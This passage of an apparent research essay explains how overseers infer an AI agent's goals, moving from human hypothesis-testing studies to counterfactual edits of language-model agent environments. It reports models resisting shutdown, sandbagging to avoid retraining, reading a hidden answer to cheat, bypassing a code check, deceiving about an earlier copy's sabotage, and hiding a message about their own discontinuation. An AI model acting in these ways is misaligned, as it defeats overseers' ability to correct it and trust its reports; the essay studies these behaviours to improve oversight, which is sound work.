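P(T | not H) = x / (1 − p) for a negative test

Positive tests, which check situations where the overseer expects the behavior, are more likely to expose a mistake when the behavior occurs in less than half of situations and the overseer expects it equally often. Suppose a self-driving car brakes in 10 of 100 possible situations, and an overseer also expects it to brake in 10 but is right about only 8. The overseer has then wrongly predicted braking in 2 situations and missed it in 2 others. A test has a 2 in 10 chance of exposing a mistake if it is drawn from the situations where the overseer expects braking, and a 2 in 90 chance if it is drawn from the rest.

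Positive testing fails when the hypothesis is so narrow that every case in H is also in T, because the first probability is then zero. This happens with "rising by two". It also happens with "the agent runs to the right-hand end when the coin is there", because the agent runs to the end in nearly every level.

Conversely, when a hypothesis is too broad, only positive tests can expose the mistake. For example, "The agent will collect any coin it can easily reach" is too broad. A level with the coin near the start is a positive test of that belief, and the agent fails to collect the coin. The same level is a negative test of the narrower belief that the agent collects coins at the right-hand end. Telling overseers to look for evidence against their beliefs is therefore rather vague advice. It would be more useful to ask them to state a belief as broadly as they are willing to defend it, then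 vary everything that shouldn't matter if it is true.

Overseers who choose the rollouts themselves can still misidentify the agent's goal. An overseer who thinks the agent is heading for the end wall could vary the wall's height and colour but not think to make it permeable. An agent that was only going right would then stop at the wall in every rollout, as the overseer expected.

### Choosing between the ideas one already has

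Later research suggests that people choose tests better than the 2-4-6 task implies. According to *Leveraging Thinking to Facilitate Causal Learning from Intervention*, both children and adults often combine positive testing with choosing tests for expected information gain. In *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*, Markant, Settles and Gureckis found that people prefer tests that distinguish between two possibilities, even when other tests would address all the possibilities at once. They point out that this doesn't look like simple confirmation bias.

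Comparing two goals at a time would not delay a CoinRun overseer much. In the earlier example with three equally likely goals, one level with a moved coin and a permeable wall would identify the goal if the predictions were certain. An overseer who tested the coin first, and the wall only if the agent ran past the coin, would need an average of 1.67 tests, because one test would be enough a third of the time and two would be needed otherwise.

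Failing to consider the right goal hurts an overseer more than choosing rollouts in an inefficient order. *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* describes active learners as looking for information that separates the hypotheses they have in mind, so choice may help less when the right hypothesis isn't among them. The antenna experiments give this some support. In a harder version of the task, the channel depended on a combination of size and angle, a kind of rule people don't expect. Markant and Gureckis found no advantage for choosing in that version. MacDonald and Frank repeated it and did find an advantage, though it seemed smaller than in the simple version. Poor initial hypotheses may therefore reduce the value of choice without removing it.

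### What happens when people explain

Asking overseers to explain the agent's behaviour as they go can expose gaps in what they know. People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 with devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. People rated their understanding highly on a seven-point scale, then lowered their ratings after trying to write a step-by-step explanation. The ratings fell again after a diagnostic question, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forward.

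An overseer who feels sure about the CoinRun agent might realize how little they understand it when they try to say what it would do if the coin were behind it. But trying to explain may be less effective with AI. In 2021, Romain Cadario and colleagues reported that people realized how little they understood when they tried to explain how a doctor identifies a possible skin cancer, and that the effect was weaker when they tried to explain how an AI system does it.

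Explaining can also make people learn less. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013), people learned to sort examples into categories. Prompting them to explain why an example belonged to its category encouraged them to look for a broad pattern, which made learning harder when the pattern had exceptions.

The exception may be the only rollout that matters to an overseer. Suppose the agent reaches the coin in twenty training levels and runs past it in one altered level. The twenty rollouts have no diagnostic value because they come from training levels, but "it wants the coin" accounts for all of them, so an overseer who had to explain all twenty-one might dismiss the last one as a slip.

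People also like simple explanations. In Lombrozo's 2007 experiments, people preferred to explain a patient's two symptoms by one disease rather than two, until they had considerable evidence that two diseases were more probable. Whether this preference would mislead an overseer depends on the agent. In Monster Gridworld, the simple goal "collect shields and apples" is a good description of an agent that keeps collecting shields once the monsters are dead. But "it follows colour" was too simple a description of the maze agents that relied on one colour channel.

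Explaining does not necessarily lead to better tests either. In *Leveraging Thinking to Facilitate Causal Learning from Intervention*, children aged five to seven had to find out which of two ways a simple causal system worked. Asking them to explain why they chose a test did not help them choose more informative ones.

### Predicting before watching

Overseers can take an active part without choosing the situations. In closed-loop teaching, for example, people drew the path they expected a robot to take before they saw the right one. *Do it yourself* (Brod, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of making a prediction. The experiment involved 95 children aged five to seven who were learning what determines how much water an object displaces.

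Half of the children predicted the result of each demonstration before seeing it. The other half saw predictions that supposedly came from another child, but the researchers had generated them with a model of an ideal learner who started with beliefs like those of the child watching. Brod and colleagues matched the beliefs because children may become confused or frustrated when they watch someone make a prediction they would never have made, which would give the children who predict an unfair advantage. Both groups saw the same demonstrations.

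The children who made their own predictions got 91% of the final questions right, compared with 81% for the others. On questions that applied the idea in new ways, they got 75% right, compared with 67%. Both differences were significant on one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction, but the difference on the new questions would not be significant on a two-tailed test (p = 0.08). The children who predicted had also started slightly ahead, with 45% against 41%, and did not improve significantly more during the experiment. Many children were close to full marks by the end, which may have hidden a difference.

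The benefit looks modest, and adults studying an agent may respond differently. But participants benefited without any control over the evidence. This is encouraging for the method described earlier, in which a designer chooses the situations and overseers predict what the agent will do. In the example with twenty-one rollouts, an overseer who had written down "it will go to the moved coin" would find it harder to dismiss the agent's behaviour as a slip.

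### Writing down rival goals

A small change to the 2-4-6 task makes it much easier. In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues told people they were looking for two rules, called Dax and Med. Rising triples were Dax and all other triples were Med. About 60% of people got the rules right at the first attempt, compared with about a fifth in Wason's original experiment. People probably did better because they now had a reason to try triples that broke their first rule, since these might help them find the other one.

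An overseer could divide the problem similarly, by asking when the agent runs to the right-hand end and when it doesn't. To answer the second question, the overseer would look for levels in which the agent stops short, and an overseer who thinks the agent wants the coin would naturally try moving the coin.

Before each test, overseers could also write down at least two possible goals and how the agent would behave under each. Someone who has written "get the coin" and "go right" can see that adding another enemy would not distinguish the two. This would prevent the most wasteful tests, though it wouldn't supply a goal the overseer hadn't thought of.

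### Watching first, then choosing

In another experiment, MacDonald and Frank gave people one block of antennas to watch and one block to design, in either order. People who watched first improved more between the blocks, designed more informative antennas, and spent less time on the training. Watching may have given them a rough hypothesis to refine, although they could also have designed better antennas because they had practised the task for longer by then. Two blocks of designing gave slightly better results than one, but took more time.

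Qian and Unhelkar recommend a similar combination for robots, in which a program's examples give people a general idea and their own examples settle the details. For goal misgeneralization, the quality of the first examples would matter a lot. The random antennas covered both channels and a wide range of sizes and angles, but twenty CoinRun training levels would show the coin in only one position, so an overseer who watched them first would begin choosing with the wrong idea. The opening set should include levels with moved coins and other changes that a designer expects to separate the likely goals. The overseer could then follow up anything odd, such as an agent that always seems to finish beside a wall, and might find a goal that the designer had missed.

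### Correcting a wrong demonstration

Teachers sometimes show students a wrong solution and ask them to find the error. Narayan, in a thesis completed in 2025, tried this with the delivery and skateboard robots from Lee and colleagues' research. Everyone watched the same correct demonstrations and then worked through the same test layouts, in one of three ways:

- 14 people predicted the robot's path.
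- 13 people predicted the path and explained their reasoning.
- 12 people saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, then drew the right path and explained that.

The wrong paths were common mistakes by participants in an earlier study. Anyone who answered wrongly saw their answer beside the correct path. All 39 people took a final test straight away, and 30 took another between 24 and 36 hours later.

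The groups did not differ significantly on either test. Between the two tests, people who had explained their reasoning or corrected wrong paths improved slightly on average, while people who had only predicted got slightly worse. The thesis's abstract describes this as better retention, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for the number of correct paths and p = 0.23 for lost reward). The group that explained without seeing wrong paths had the largest fall in lost reward, so there is no sign that the wrong paths caused the improvement.

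Narayan also sorted the people who wrote explanations by how they usually reasoned. Most reasoned about rewards, but four mostly restated the task and three mostly said how confident or confused they were. The two people who coded the explanations agreed 78% of the time. Some explanations were very short or made no sense, which suggests that a text box alone doesn't make people think.

The study was too small to show whether the method works. Narayan estimates that detecting an effect would take at least 20 people in each group, and perhaps 40. The thesis cites research on mathematics teaching suggesting that wrong examples help students who already know a subject more than they help beginners.

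For CoinRun, a designer could make a convincing wrong demonstration by training a second agent with the coin in random places, so that it learns to pursue the coin. The overseer would watch this agent turn back for a moved coin, predict how the original agent would have acted differently, and then see what the original agent did. The overseer should do this only after seeing the original agent in a few altered levels. Someone who had seen only training levels would have no grounds for calling the demonstration wrong, and might remember it as further evidence that the original agent pursues the coin.

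## Does changing one thing reveal one cause?

Someone who watches a contrast pair will naturally attribute the difference in behaviour to whatever changed. That inference is fairly safe if only the coin has moved. It is less safe with agents built on language models, which act by writing text and running commands. Their situations consist mostly of words, so a single new sentence can change what the agent takes its task to be, how serious the task seems and whether the situation looks like a test.

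For these agents, a counterfactual rollout starts from an edited prompt or environment, such as one where a file the agent will read has been changed. The same prompt can lead to different actions across runs, so researchers sample many responses with and without the edit and compare how often the behaviour occurs.

Most recent research of this kind is about motives in general. A misgeneralized goal is one possible motive for a worrying action, but the agent may also have misread its instructions or thought the situation was a puzzle. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), a post on how to investigate such actions, treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts, which is close to what "goal" means here.

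### Shutdown resistance

In an experiment by Palisade Research, a language model works through maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it receives a warning that using the command again will shut it down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the results for 13 models. The three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and kept answering questions 88% to 95% of the time.

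Self-preservation was the salient explanation, the one that came to mind most easily. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested it in a similar set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted the model as complying only if its very next action was to run the command that would shut it down. These are the results, from 1,000 runs of each version:

| What the model faced | Complied |
|---|---|
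| Shutdown message during the task, with no advance notice | 7% |
| Advance notice, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions that shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The model's written reasoning was consistent with a simpler explanation, that it hadn't identified which instruction took priority. When it didn't comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. Sometimes it wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

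Even the successful edit changed two things. It gave shutdown priority and told the model to comply by running the command again. The team added the second part because the model sometimes did nothing, apparently to accept the shutdown, and this counted as non-compliance. Some of the last 16% was therefore probably confusion about how to comply, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

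Critics replied that a model might obey a clear instruction and still have a drive to avoid shutdown. It may have worked out that staying on helps with almost any task, but given the instruction more weight. They also doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful action that might help a model with its task.

The model's compliance in the last row of the table counts against a strong desire to survive for its own sake, because nothing there gives shutdown priority. But the critics worry about a model that resists shutdown only in order to finish its task. Such a model would also comply once the task was done, as would a merely confused one, so the result can't distinguish them. The DeepMind team itself concluded that the set-up was too ambiguous to support much of a conclusion about self-preservation either way.

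The effect of an instruction can depend on its wording. Thorstad reports that when Palisade told models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A clearer version reduced Grok 4's resistance to 67%, and telling it that the shutdown instruction outranked all others reduced it to 2%. Testing only the first two wordings would have given a much more alarming result.

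### When one cause hides another

Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues (2026) investigated several suspicious actions by language models, in a kind of work they call model forensics. In one case, they asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to improve a company's email asking investors for money. A file in the company's records showed that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by disclosing this in the email. When the researchers replaced the file's contents with something harmless, the model never blew the whistle.

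They then edited the file and the prompt to find out why:

| Edit | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Move the company itself from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Add an assessment that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| State that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| Remove a line about the work being automated and rarely reviewed | 51% |
| Remove the ethical content, so the product tracks vehicles, not people | 35% |
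| Remove several of the main factors together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical content had the largest effect of any single edit, but the model still blew the whistle in about a third of runs. The country seemed to matter very little, since the six-point difference could easily be chance.

That changed once the researchers removed the stronger causes, which were the ethical and legal triggers. The next table shows the rates after that removal. The clue in the left-hand column is a line in the file about how the company had described its client to investors only in vague terms.

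| Clue about the vague description | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 18% | 13% |
| Removed | 19% | 3% |

Removing the clue alone made no real difference, and changing the country alone made little. Doing both cut the rate from 18% to 3%. An investigator who tested one edit at a time would have concluded that neither mattered. This is called masking. In a simple case from CoinRun, making the end wall permeable reveals nothing while the coin is still in front of the wall.

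Arithmetic explains part of the masking. Suppose that each reason for whistleblowing works independently, and that the country alone would cause it in 15% of runs. If other reasons lead to whistleblowing in 59% of runs, the country can make a difference only in the remaining 41%, so it adds 0.15 × 0.41, or about 6 points. If the other reasons lead to it in 3% of runs, the country adds 0.15 × 0.97, or about 15 points. The measured differences were 6 and 16 points.

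The same sum predicts a 13-point difference between the countries when the clue is present, but the measured difference was 5. So the two reasons don't seem to be independent. Either one may be enough to make the company look untrustworthy, and the second then adds little.

Another edit complicated the ethical explanation. The researchers kept the surveillance in the file but changed who would receive the email. Whistleblowing ranged from 88% for the company's board to 11% for its landlords, and was only 29% for a reporter and 23% for a regulator. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues infer that the model was protecting people with money at stake rather than objecting to surveillance wherever it could. That is plausible, but an email to a landlord also has a different purpose from one to a board, and leaving out the client may mislead the landlord less. Changing the recipient therefore changes several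 things the model's motive could depend on.

### Edits that do too little or too much

An edit can fail to change what the investigator meant to change. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this an incomplete intervention. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues came across one while studying sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. They gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test and a document saying that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%, and would instead train the skill out of it. R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could do the sums.

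Self-preservation was again the obvious explanation for the sandbagging, but in its reasoning R1 often seemed to think that the user wanted a low score. The researchers therefore added a sentence saying that the test was meant to measure its maximum ability. Sandbagging fell, but only to 34.9%. R1's reasoning suggested that the remainder also had a cause other than self-preservation, because R1 often mentioned the new sentence and then gave reasons to disregard it.

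More thorough edits reduced sandbagging to about 6% in one version and 4.2% in another. OpenAI's o3 went from sandbagging in 31.6% of runs to none. The researchers conclude that confusion explains nearly all of the behaviour, though they are less sure about o3 because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

They describe the two versions as independent, but both removed the same phrase about deployment and made the document longer. Both also made the consequences less prominent, by marking them as a note for developers or moving them to a list of past changes, so a model that cared about those consequences might have given them less weight. Confusion is still the better explanation, since R1 expressed it in its reasoning, but the edits don't fully isolate it as the cause.

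Other edits change more than the one thing they are meant to test. In a guessing game, Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 attempts to find a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time. The game's code revealed where the answer was stored, and the model cheated by reading the answer in 76.8% of runs. The researchers presented the task as a casual game to test whether the pressure of a serious evaluation was responsible, and cheating fell to 56.5%.

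The modest 20-point drop understates the effect of pressure, because the casual version also made the model more likely to treat the task as a hacking puzzle, in which finding a hidden answer is the whole point. The edit therefore removed one motive for cheating and added another. If the puzzle framing added 10 points, for example, removing the pressure must have subtracted 30 to give the measured drop of 20. The contrast pair shows only the net change, so two opposite effects of equal size would have looked like no effect.

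### Checking an explanation another way

Reading the reasoning exposed both problems, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour. Investigators also can't look up the true motive. *Model Incrimination* (2026), a conference paper that applies similar methods in six environments, therefore relies on agreement between independent experiments.

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues tried this with another case of deception. R1 found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself, in which the copy admitted making a test too easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 said no in 46.9% of runs, compared with 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead. R1's reasoning suggested that it was trying to be consistent with its earlier self.

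R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions, 12.2% and 16.6%, which is evidence against it trusting its own notes more. The researchers then had R1 reason about the original note, but rejected and regenerated any sentence about who had written it. Deception fell to 33.0%. This supports the idea that R1's reasoning about the author contributed to the deception, though the drop of about 14 points is only a third of the drop from changing the author. The rest may have come from influences that R1 never put into words, or from something else that changing the author affected.

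Asking the model about its motives gave less consistent results. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify changing the investor email, it mentioned protecting investors and legal compliance more often than ethics. But when it had to rank a list of motives, it put human rights first, which agreed with the edits.

A better check is to vary the suspected cause by degrees. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which a check blocked Kimi K2 Thinking from saving its work because of old errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, and it complained in its reasoning about how much work the fixes would be. If it was avoiding effort, it should bypass the check less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and it did. A side effect of one edit could easily cause a single drop, but it is less likely to cause a steady decline that matches the amount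 of work.

The investigators also checked whether the model knew that its user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it never tried to hide the shortcut. They treat this as only weak evidence that it didn't know, because the model might have recognized the test, failed to understand the choice, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up.

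### Automated investigators

All this takes a lot of work, and an overseer could hand much of it to another AI system. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe one called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each.
2. A second model, the investigator, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
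3. The investigator tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, measuring how often the behaviour occurs after each one.
4. A separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, giving the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which didn't match what they did. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

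The investigator's explanations may be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues rely instead on narrower claims that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs. They count a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15, and they exclude claims in between. The wide gap makes random variation less likely to cause a wrong label. With 30 responses on each side and a rate near 50%, the measured difference has a standard error of about 13 points.

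These rules would give odd results in the whistleblowing case. Moving the company to Sweden changed the rate by 6 points, so the rules would count the claim that the move mattered as false. Removing the ethical content, the largest single cause, changed the rate by 30 points, so the rules would leave out the claim that the ethical content mattered. The rules suit behaviour with one dominant trigger, like Gemma's mistake. For other behaviour, "false" means only that the edit had little effect by itself.

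Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test whether looking inside a model helps predict the effect of an edit. An AI predictor read a transcript and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The first tool answers questions about the activations, the second describes them in ordinary language, and the third breaks them into labelled features.

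None of the three tools improved the predictions made by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the transcript had already revealed those. The predictors needed the causal link between them. The output of the tool that writes descriptions included an explicit link for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit mattered. In their summary, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive only.

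The predictors were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tools would help a human overseer. People might notice things that the predictors missed. They might also become more confident without becoming more accurate, as they have with other explanations.

The same kinds of tools had done better in earlier tests, in which researchers deliberately trained a hidden behaviour into a model. For *AuditBench*, for example, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with behaviours such as secret political loyalties, which the models wouldn't admit to when asked. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a planted behaviour can show up in the activations as an idea that appears nowhere in the prompt, which makes it easy to spot. The natural behaviours that CHIVE finds usually depend on something visible in the prompt. A misgeneralized goal is a bit like both, because nobody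 plants it deliberately but the agent carries it from one situation to the next, so it is unclear which of these results is the better guide.

CHIVE also explains one behaviour on one prompt at a time. To identify a goal, an investigator would have to find the same cause in many situations.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests sending only the most suspicious incidents to automated investigators or human auditors, after cheaper monitoring has flagged them. Developers would need to save the transcript and files so that investigators could recreate each incident. Investigators may still be unable to recreate it if the agent was using live websites or services that have since changed.

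### Changing many things at random

Masking is a reason to test combinations of edits, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twelve factors that can each be present or absent give 4,096. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) therefore sampled combinations at random.

The team at the UK AI Security Institute built 11 environments in which a model could act against its users' intentions. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could hide a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers chose 12 factors to vary. Six were strategic factors, which should matter to an agent working out how to achieve its goal. These included a threat of replacement and a conflict between the agent's goal and the humans'. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and instructions about how independently to act.

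They set the factors independently in each run and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. The effect of each factor is therefore an average over many combinations of the others. They estimated the effects with this formula:

odds of acting against users' intentions = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

Each F is the setting of a factor, each c is what that setting contributes, and b is a baseline for the particular model and environment. The researchers report effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 would raise a rate from 5% to about 10%, or from 33% to about 50%.

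Averaging reduces masking but doesn't remove it. In the whistleblowing case, changing the country multiplied the odds by about 1.3 when every other cause was present and by 7.6 when the main ones were absent. A formula that only adds up separate contributions would give the country a single figure in between. Researchers would need to include a term for the country paired with another clue to discover that the country's effect depends on that clue.

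Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict with humans, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. *SchemeArena* (2026), a later stress test of five agents, also found that adding a long-term goal increased scheming the most.

Whether the forbidden action would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't calculating consequences very closely. But the researchers had signalled this factor more subtly than the others and couldn't be sure the models had registered it, so this may be another incomplete intervention.

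The effect of goal conflict is also hard to interpret, even though it was one of the largest. Some recent Claude models failed to send an email that their user had requested, and nearly all of these failures occurred when there was a conflict. In the transcripts, the models often asked the user for clarification first, which may be a sensible response to tension in an office. UK AISI says in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* that it has less evidence about why the factors have their effects. A conflict might lead a model to pursue its own goal against people, or it might just draw the model's attention to an opportunity. More than 600,000 runs gave a good estimate of how much the conflict mattered, but they did not show which of these was happening.

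### Situations tuned to produce misbehaviour

When Järviniemi and colleagues first ran their environments, they typically saw no misbehaviour, so they had to adjust the environments until some appeared. This risks circular analysis, in which the search for a behaviour produces the evidence about its cause.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a threat of replacement makes a model misbehave. The threat actually has no effect, and the model misbehaves in 10% of runs whatever the wording. The researcher tries 20 wordings that include the threat, with ten runs of each. There is a 77% chance that at least one wording will produce misbehaviour in three or more of its ten runs. The researcher keeps that wording, removes the threat and runs it again. The misbehaviour rate will probably fall back towards 10%, and the threat will seem to have been the cause.

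Running the chosen wording again with the threat would expose this mistake. A subtler bias would remain if the wording worked only in combination with the threat. To guard against both, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each adjustment on randomly chosen models and random combinations of factors, so that they weren't tuning the environments to one combination. They think this makes their comparisons between factors fair. Random testing doesn't make the environments typical of ordinary use, and some models' reasoning included suspicions of a test.

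An overseer who searches for revealing CoinRun levels could make the same mistake. Among thousands of levels with the coin in its usual place, the agent will miss the coin in a few by chance. If the overseer changes the scenery in one of those and the agent succeeds, the original scenery will look like the cause of the failure. Running the original level several more times would show that the scenery wasn't the cause.

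Gerson Kroiz, Aditya Singh and colleagues (2026), who built more than 20 environments for their investigations, suggest how to avoid such problems from the start. A good environment produces behaviour that has several plausible causes and isn't an obvious result of the model's training. The user's wishes should be clear, and the situation should be realistic. Nothing in the environment should suggest both the bad action and a reason for it.

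Kroiz, Singh and colleagues give a test for each. For example, if clarifying the instructions makes the behaviour disappear, the instructions were probably the cause. Their environments don't pass every test. The number-guessing game is unrealistic, since no competent examiner would leave the answer where the model could find it. The note to R1 ended with a line hoping that it would understand, and R1 deceived much less often when they removed that line. They say that current models rarely show the behaviour they want to study unless the environment is somewhat contrived, though reward hacking and deception do occur in realistic coding tasks.

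*If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that the model should have a legitimate way to do what the user wants. Otherwise, a bad action may show only that the model had no alternative. Putting CoinRun's coin within easy reach serves the same purpose. Several motives can explain the agent's behavior in the starting situation, as long as the agent could have behaved well and the investigator can then make edits that would lead those motives to produce different behavior.
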